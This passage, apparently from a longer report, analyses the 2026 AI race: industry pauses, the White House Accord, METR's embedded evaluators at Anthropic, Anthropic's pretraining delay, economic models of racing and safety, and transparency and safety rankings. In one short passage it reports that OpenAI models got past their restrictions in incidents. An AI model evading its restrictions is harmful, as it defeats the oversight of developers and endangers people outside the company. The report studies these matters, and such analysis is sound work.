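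Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

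Musk's qualification matters in judging all of these pauses. A company that withholds a finished model from customers gives up revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one, so the pause does little to slow its technical progress.

Amodei's plan revived the complaint that safety rules protect incumbents. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made that complaint in November, when Amodei proposed legislation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Alberto reported that the Chinese newspaper Global Times had accused Amodei in September of wanting to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

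These critics could cite Amodei's own words. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if all the leaders slow down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But a rule that covers only the most advanced models imposes no direct costs on a company like Argil, and if it binds only the leaders, it gives those just behind them time to catch up. Compliance costs would fall mainly on a smaller company that tried to reach the frontier.

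### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

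Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of these duties obliges a company to delay a model or limits how fast it may develop the next one. Because all six companies signed, none can claim that hiring auditors puts it at a disadvantage against the other five. But without enforcement, a company can choose a lenient auditor and still say it has kept its word.

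Anthropic was the first to act on the promise about evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had tested OpenAI's models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, which checks for biological risks, has less access and still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI had so far only promised to bring in evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

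Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Rivalry can therefore weaken even a review that lasts months, because a company may keep important details from evaluators in case a competitor reads their report. thezvi thinks this is partly why the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised. Experts also told Reuters that evaluators may not be independent if the companies choose them.

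In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The finding supports Amodei's argument for a slowdown and probably also pleases investors. A harder test of METR's independence will come when it finds something Anthropic would rather keep quiet.

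### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining, or initial training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that customers could still use all of Anthropic's existing models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

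Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to security, alignment and monitoring, and had already fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable ones during the first 14 days after training, although safety research could go ahead.

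Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on all leading developers. Anthropic will wait 14 days alone, and says it would wait the longer period if its rivals had to. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to the company. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment that Anthropic might extend. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days absurdly short. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts to improve itself, in which case the waits would total only twelve weeks.

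Anthropic's six-week delay was most likely real, because the company disclosed it in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or could check when pretraining starts. But the same critic found the delay in the prospectus, which Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling its shares. In it, the company told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The date of the filing also shows that Amodei did not invent the delay for publicity after the listing.

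Anthropic kept launching products before the hold on general releases. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the same week as OpenAI's second pause, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents, Freedom Bunker reported.

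So far there is little sign that either company lost customers or investors because of the pauses. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day of Amodei's announcement, at $98.85, compared with an offer price of $83. But funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for its late-September figure, which was far above the roughly $40 billion that the press had reported in mid-August.

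These figures come too early to settle the matter, because postponing pretraining hurts a company later, when its finished model reaches customers after a competitor's. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the effect should appear in 2027.

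### Choice, compulsion or a comfortable lead

The risk of lawsuits and tighter regulation can easily explain OpenAI's two training pauses, without supposing that its leaders had become more cautious by nature. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models had got past their restrictions, and another attack on outsiders could have brought both consequences. This explanation also fits Anthropic's August measures. It fits less well for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of its own test results, before any customer had used the model. The earlier incidents had probably made the company take such results more seriously.

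Anthropic's actions in April and November are the best evidence of free choice, because no public incident forced them. Some of that work also served its commercial interests. Even a company indifferent to public safety would want to guard its model weights, since anyone who steals them gets an expensive product for nothing. Retraining staff on alignment problems and holding back finished models are harder to explain by commercial interest.

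Anthropic also had enough of a lead to wait. Alberto considered it and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else in September, and Amodei says that setting an example works better for the company in the lead. He estimated that by holding back Mythos from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. A developer that trails its rivals has no such lead to give up. Meta, which delayed a Muse model without being in front, is a possible exception.

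Incidents probably explain most of what happened in August and September, while Anthropic could delay voluntarily because it had a lead. Either way, competition did not make restraint impossible, because two fierce competitors slowed down and neither has visibly suffered for it. Competition may still limit restraint, since the training pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks, both companies kept selling their existing models throughout, and Anthropic wants a law before it will wait much longer.

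## What economic models predict about rivalry and safety

Anthropic says it would accept a much longer waiting period for its new models if its rivals had to wait as long. An invented example shows how a company can have good reasons to want a rule that it would not follow alone.

### A launch decision with invented numbers

An incumbent and a start-up have each built a chatbot on the same technology. The probability that the technology is safe is 0.8, and either both chatbots are safe or neither is. Each company can launch now or wait one period, during which its tests will show for certain whether the technology is safe. The companies decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choice.

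If the technology is safe, a company that launches early earns 20 from early sales, and the later market is worth another 100. The companies split that later market equally unless only one launched early, in which case it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If the technology is safe and only the start-up launches early, the incumbent also loses 20 of its existing business. If the technology is unsafe, an early launch costs the start-up 120. It costs the incumbent 220, because the incumbent has more of a reputation to lose.

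A start-up that launches alone can therefore expect 0.8 × (20 + 70) − 0.2 × 120 = 48. The same arithmetic gives the other expected payoffs, with the start-up's first in each pair:

| | Incumbent waits | Incumbent launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Start-up waits** | 40, 40 | 24, 28 |
| **Start-up launches** | 48, 8 | 32, 12 |

The start-up launches whatever it expects the incumbent to do, because by launching it gets 48 rather than 40 if the incumbent waits, and 32 rather than 24 if the incumbent launches. The incumbent would wait if the start-up waited, since it would get 40 rather than 28. But the start-up launches, so the incumbent launches too and gets 12 rather than 8. The start-up ends up with 32 and the incumbent with 12, although each would have had 40 if both had waited. The public also faces a one-in-five chance of an unsafe product that tests would have caught.

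The incumbent launches early only because of the threat to its existing business. Otherwise, it would let the start-up go first. An early launch loses the incumbent 28 on average in the first period and gains it 16 later through a larger market share. It also avoids an expected loss of 16 from the existing business, which brings the total benefit to 32, more than the loss of 28.

The start-up would wait if an unsafe launch cost it more than 160 instead of 120, and the incumbent would then wait too. The start-up would also wait if launching first gave it less than 60 of the later market. The example therefore shows only that careful companies can end up in a race without misjudging the risk. Economists have built models to find out when this happens.

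### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

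A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its own project more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

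In this version, more teams and more enmity (e) reduce safety, while a higher µ increases it because skill then matters more than cutting corners. If µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose full safety, but five would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leading team only needs to be fast enough to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so it takes more risk when its rival is close. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster is about 42% when capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows any capability, including its own.

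*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model that the winner will donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which improves safety just as lower enmity does. If the winner gives away half, and the companies value the donations as highly as their own profits, the 42% falls to 23%. If they consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, the figure falls only to 28%. Companies are unlikely to value donations as highly as their own profits, and a company that owed the money might be powerful enough not to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge the enforcement problem but think companies have so much to gain from a safer race that they would look for credible ways to commit.

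### First-mover advantage and the fear of missing out

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) treats launch dates in the most detail. As in the opening example, two companies choose between launching now and testing first. But in this model the companies are identical, their tests are imperfect, and their products may carry similar or unrelated risks.

Each product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product with the whole market earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker L. If a company launches early, everyone learns whether its product is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one before the next period. If it waits, it runs private tests that catch an unsafe product with probability β and never flag a safe one. A company that launches a safe product alone keeps a share k of the later market, where k is more than half. The parameter ρ measures how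 closely the two products' risks match. The authors expect ρ to be fairly high because many AI systems build on a few similar models.

They concentrate on cases in which an early launch loses money on average in the first period. If tests are also perfect, a launch reveals nothing that a test would not, and the two companies together do best by waiting. But each company also considers its first-mover advantage, which is worth

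δ × (1 − λ) × (1 − λ + ρλ) × (k − ½),

where δ is the weight of the later period. In words, it is the weighted probability that both products are safe, multiplied by the extra market share.

If this advantage is larger than the expected first-period loss, each company launches whatever the other does. If it is less than half the loss, both wait. In between, each company does what it expects the other to do, so both launching and both waiting are equilibria. The lower limit is half the loss because companies that launch together share the early market and its losses. Choi and colleagues call a race of this kind "FOMO-driven", after the fear of missing out.

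Whether the companies race depends partly on how much of the later market the first to launch keeps. In an invented example with λ = 0.55, L = 1, δ = 1 and perfectly matching risks, the expected first-period loss is 0.10. If the first company keeps 60%, its advantage is worth 0.045 and both wait. At 70% it is worth 0.09, and each may launch for fear that the other will. At 80% it is worth 0.135, and each launches whatever it expects the other to do. If the risks are unrelated, the advantage at 80% falls to 0.06, so each launches only if it expects the other to. Similar products make a race more likely because a company whose own product is safe will then probably face a safe rival, and a head start is worth more when there is a rival in the market.

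A race driven by fear should be easier to prevent than one in which launching is the better choice whatever the rival does. When fear drives the race, both companies would rather wait, so each needs only a good reason to believe that the other will. Outside observers could not tell the two kinds of race apart from the launches alone, because both companies would hurry in either case.

Competition can also lead to too few early launches. When tests are poor and the products are similar, each company wants the other to launch first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may then hold back, even if launching would increase their combined earnings. When the products' risks are unrelated, a company may instead wait in the hope that its rival's product will fail and leave it the whole market. Google learned from another company's launch when it rehired Character.AI's founders, though it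 probably hadn't planned to.

Better testing does not steadily reduce the danger of a race, because companies with better tests lose more by skipping them. When tests are very poor, waiting teaches a company little, and an early launch can be the best way to learn even without a rival. Good tests make waiting valuable, but competition can destroy that value.

### Who pays when a product fails

The opening example suggests that a large enough penalty stops a race. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci calculate how large the penalty should be for a company with no competitors. Suppose a safe product gives the company a profit of 1 and consumers a benefit of C, while an unsafe one does damage D to society, of which the company pays L. The company will launch at the right time for society if L = D/(1 + C). If consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, the company should pay a quarter of the damage. If it had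 to pay for all the damage, it would be too cautious, because it would receive only a quarter of the benefit.

With two companies, this rule makes their combined interests match society's, but each still wants to be first. The paper therefore suggests that governments also either reduce the advantage of launching first, for example by supporting open models, or regulate risky launches directly. A higher penalty could stop the race without such measures, but unless tests are perfect, it would also discourage companies from launching good products that have passed them.

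Liability also does less to deter a company with few assets. If the start-up in the opening example has only 100, it will lose at most 100 even if a court awards 160. Character.AI, which ended in bankruptcy, might therefore have made the same decisions even if it had faced a much larger penalty. An incumbent like Google can pay, so it has more reason to be careful, which leaves the riskiest launches to companies that cannot pay.

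Liability also matters when one company trains a model and others build products on it. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supplier that sells access to a language model to at least two competing companies. In one example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. Mistakes cost the agencies money, but the supplier loses neither money nor reputation directly. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more safety training data, which makes mistakes rarer.

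In this model, competition increases spending on safety. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can serve customers more cheaply and take business from the others, so agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit its safety work brings to the agencies. Making the supplier liable leads to similar results, according to Tsoy. Minimum safety standards for either the agencies or the supplier would increase spending, although very strict ones could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

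The result covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and bad advice, but Tsoy excludes catastrophes. More safety than maximises industry profit may still be too little for the public. The mechanism also depends on customers or regulators noticing mistakes and penalising the company for them, which Character.AI's young users mostly did not do.

### How many competitors are dangerous

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. For example, with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

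*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that having more companies in the race can increase the danger. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more companies split the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

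They also find that once the number of companies passes a critical level, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that level, each company can expect to gain from achieving it. In UChicago Harris' *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives call AI dangerous and still build it as fast as they can. These executives may also sincerely want rules that slow everyone down, although a company that expects to win has the same reason to race even if it isn't worried at all.

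In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether this makes it safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can make development safer because companies spend some of them on safety, so a government that limited computing power might increase the danger. The paper suggests that more promising policies would be to support companies while reducing the number of competitors, or to run a cautious public project that encourages private companies to slow down.

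A year earlier, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It found that the danger requires at least two competitors but that additional ones reduce recklessness. All players in that model choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. Since Polborn worked on both models, the disagreement comes from their assumptions and not from rival schools of thought. The companies' histories cannot settle the disagreement, because the number of developers grew at the same time as their models, tools and political surroundings changed.

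### What rivals can see

Companies can change speed from month to month and respond to each other, but in the models so far they decide only once or twice. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can keep adjusting in this way, and ask when self-interest alone would make them slow down.

At every moment, each of the two companies chooses a development speed between zero and one. Outside progress in safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant rate, g. If the more capable company exceeds that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk per unit of time, which economists call the hazard, stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above the safe level. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability rises.

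Suppose that both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety research. The model then implies that both would be better off pacing than racing once racing carried an effective hazard above 10% a year. But each could still gain by getting ahead of the other, so the model has three ranges of hazard. The companies race when the hazard is low, only pacing can last when it is high, and either can last in between. In that middle range, two identical industries could behave in opposite ways, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

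Pacing is more likely when safety research is faster and companies are more patient. But if the hazard rises steadily with the distance from safety, companies could still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they can. Paying for more safety research would therefore help, but it would not guarantee restraint.

Pacing does not require both companies to slow down at the same time. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader develops to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then pauses. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 loosely resembles this pause, although the company wanted the time for its own safety work, which is not part of the model.

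Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if a company's latest capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. Breaking away then becomes more tempting, because the company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The opening example is similar. If the incumbent could see the start-up's launch and match it immediately, the start-up would wait, because it would get 40 from waiting and only 32 from a joint launch.

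Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach the seemingly opposite conclusion, that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to anyone who cuts corners. Knowing about a close rival only makes these teams more afraid of losing. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, which discourages rivals from speeding up in the first place. Openness is therefore more likely to help if companies can see a rival speeding up early enough to react.

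Withholding a finished model reduces the risk that customers will misuse it. By this reasoning, though, the longer a company keeps the model internal, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the harder it is for competitors to judge how far ahead the company is. Evaluators with access to internal systems could reduce this problem, but only if they can publish enough for competitors to trust their findings.

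### The prize and the shared danger

A company may go too fast because it wants to win or because it ignores part of the danger it creates for others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these reasons in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each company in the model decides what share of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Reaching the final stage earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stood to gain, but each company counts only its own share of the added hazard.

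Gan models the period between AI that can automate the engineering work in machine learning and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their combined gains, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed several other inputs.

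If companies stopped competing for the prize but still ignored part of the danger to others, over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule would disappear. That figure assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. With a 25% chance, it would be 69%. These shares depend on the order of the calculation, because ending the contest would remove less of the difference if companies already took the whole danger into account. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

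Competition looks so important partly because of how Gan measured it. At the assumed racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083, but impatience and the ignored danger together explain why companies would forgo only 0.0075 of that reduction. Gan attributes the rest to competition, and sets its strength so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. If companies race for another reason, such as overconfidence about safety, the calculation will wrongly attribute that to competition too.

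The common rule is also close to a ban on capability research, and far stricter than anything Amodei has proposed. Computing power keeps growing in the model, so a company that halves its research share delays the end only from 18 months to about 22. By Gan's formula, a company that kept its research share constant would have to hold it below 0.1% of its computing power to extend the period to 69 months.

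In this model, one company's restraint has much less effect than a rule for all companies, because the others slow down only partly. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, and expect competitors to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. The pauses of 2026 partly support both views. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, but xAI did not slow down with them.

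Gan's model also predicts that the White House Accord's audits could make companies safer at a given speed but would leave each company with the same reason to go fast. In the model, even a rule that made every company devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%.

If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, open releases come late and leave out a lot, and DeepSeek's R1 led OpenAI to promise earlier launches. Wider sharing could also make companies' products more alike, which makes a race more likely in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's model.

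### Which assumptions fit the companies

| Model | What companies choose | What encourages haste | What encourages caution | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | How much safety to trade for speed | Close rivals, enmity and usually more teams | A large lead, or a shared prize | Teams decide only once |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether to launch or test first | First-mover advantage, similar products, fear of missing out | Liability and a smaller first-mover advantage | Identical companies that cannot invest in safety |
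| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | More companies sharing the same resources | Credible commitments, fewer companies, a cautious public project | Concerns a race to AGI, not ordinary launches |
| Tsoy | How much to spend on safety training | Suppliers receive only part of the benefit | Competition among companies that pay for mistakes; minimum standards | No catastrophes |
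| Fudenberg and Koh | How fast to develop at each moment | Low hazard and hidden capabilities | High hazard, faster safety research, patience | Companies cannot speed up safety research |
| Gan | What share of computing power goes to capability research | The prize, and more companies | A common speed rule, or immediate publication | Illustrative inputs; safety effort is fixed |

The company cases support the assumption that an incumbent and a start-up face different risks, as Google and OpenAI did in 2022. The opening example includes this difference, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci leave it out of their model, while acknowledging that real companies approach safety differently.

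The evidence for a lasting first-mover advantage is mixed. Microsoft's Schillace believed in one, but Google recovered after starting late and Character.AI failed despite starting early. An executive's belief in the advantage is enough to predict behaviour. If both companies in the opening example wrongly expected the first to keep 70% of the market, they would race exactly as before and lose money pursuing a nonexistent advantage. In that case, a government could reduce the pressure by publishing good evidence about market shares, which would be much easier than breaking up a real advantage.

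Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's assumption of similar risks is only partly correct. The companies drew on the same published research, and their early chatbots all made things up, but their safeguards differed widely in strength in Cisco's test. The economic model's assumption that a company can withdraw an unsafe product holds for Bing's chatbot but not for a downloadable model like LLaMA.

Companies had to divide staff and computing power between speed and safety in 2026, as Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues assume, but better tools also made some safety tests faster. Four of the six models depend on a shared catastrophe that has not happened, so past launches cannot show how much companies fear it. Character.AI and Grok harmed users and people who did not use them, but competitors lost little or nothing.

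All six models also treat a company as a single decision-maker that knows everything its employees know. In reality, a warning can fail to reach executives, as apparently happened with the early complaints about Bing's chatbot. The company can then launch too early even when waiting would be in its own interest, and neither higher liability nor a smaller first-mover advantage will help much in that situation.

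## An experiment and cross-company measurements

Economic models predict that companies take more risk when a rival is close or might launch first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave this way when they play a simple game against each other. Other researchers have measured how races affect the quality of scientific work and how much AI developers disclose about their models. This evidence doesn't depend on what insiders remember about one company.

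### A two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them to play rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced the company by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, bringing in 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe move. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced further won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

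Unsafe moves put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. A player who made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. A player who made unsafe moves half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting data, and these failed. They expected players to choose safe moves more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the difference was practically zero. They also expected players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. Players did make more unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 10%, but the researchers added that level only after seeing the earlier results.

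The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the rules of the game made a single unsafe move very profitable at either level. If both players move safely for nine rounds, the expected length of a race, each earns 59. A player who makes one unsafe move against a safe rival wins the whole prize and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player's expected payoff is about 103 when the maximum is 60% and about 99 when it is 90%.

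Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, with the other measured factors held equal.

The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the one who was behind was more likely to make an unsafe move next. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance if there were no real effect, was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely than those behind to make another. In the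 type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, the p-values for the rival's last move (0.057) and the position in the race (0.064) were both slightly above 0.05.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was bound to lose faced no penalty for unsafe moves. A start-up without the money to pay damages is in a somewhat similar position, but a real company can harm people and face lawsuits even if it never takes the lead.

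The experiment cannot show whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival, every pair competed under the same rules, and nobody was guaranteed a share of the prize. Participants without a rival might have made just as many unsafe moves, since these paid more in every round. The link between one player's move and the other's next move is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, because both moves depend on what happened earlier in the race.

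Han received funding for research on this subject from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. But he and his co-author reported their failed predictions in the paper's abstract, which makes it less likely that they shaped the results to suit a funder.

### Races to publish in biology

Better evidence about the effect of racing itself comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of the quality of each structure scientists submit. They reasoned that scientists who keep working on a structure improve it but risk losing the credit to someone who publishes first. They therefore expected the most promising structures to attract the most competitors and be the most rushed.

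The data matched this prediction. Structures that looked more promising in advance drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. Hill and Stein estimate that improving these low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion for the period since the repository's founding in 1971.

Promising structures might be harder to work out, which would lower their quality even without a race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. Among these scientists, the link between a structure's promise and its quality was weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been equally strong in both groups. This is good evidence that competition lowers quality, although scientists were not randomly assigned to the groups, which may differ in other ways, such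 as funding.

The comparison with AI companies has limits. Low quality in a scientific result is different from danger. Other scientists can improve a flawed structure in a database, whereas a flawed chatbot can harm its users at once. The scientists who build a structure also decide when it is ready, while a large AI company has separate reviewers who can object, although executives may overrule them.

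An earlier study of the same field, Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that winners of a race receive more attention but not all the rewards. Teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists rush even though second place is worth a lot. Google's recovery after its late start suggests that second place can be worth a lot in AI too, so a modest first-mover advantage may be enough to make companies hurry.

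### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about subjects such as training data, energy use and their models' effects on society. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

The fall in the average score in 2025 looks worse than it was because the researchers changed the indicators that year, made several of them stricter, and scored four developers for the first time. Those four averaged only about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so including them accounts for roughly half of the drop.

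Some developers did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic was among those that stopped preparing one, so the researchers gathered its information themselves.

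Competition gives developers a reason to hide their training data and computing power, since a rival could learn from both. But a developer can keep these secret and still test its models thoroughly. Wan and colleagues found that developers generally disclosed that they had tested for risks, but said little about their methods and rarely gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The index is therefore better evidence about secrecy than about precautionary review.

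A company's customers seem to affect its transparency score more than its age does. IBM, one of the oldest technology companies, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which scored next highest, are young companies, but all three sell mainly to businesses. Business customers often need documentation before they can use a model, so competition for them may well increase disclosure. xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored lowest, both at 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes such differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry.

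### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety work. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Risk assessment is the area most relevant to precautionary review, and it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding faults.

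The table combines these grades with the transparency scores. The safety scores run from 0 to 4.3. In the transparency index, the middle group of seven developers averaged 36 and the bottom group of three averaged 15.

| Developer | Overall safety score, 2026 | Risk assessment grade, 2026 | Transparency, 2025 | Change in transparency since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | Middle group | −5 |
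| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Middle group | −14 |
| Google | 2.01 (C) | C+ | Middle group | −6 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | 31 | −29 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | Not scored | None |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | F | 26 | First scored in 2025 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | 14 | First scored in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | 32 | First scored in 2025 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | Bottom group | −37 |

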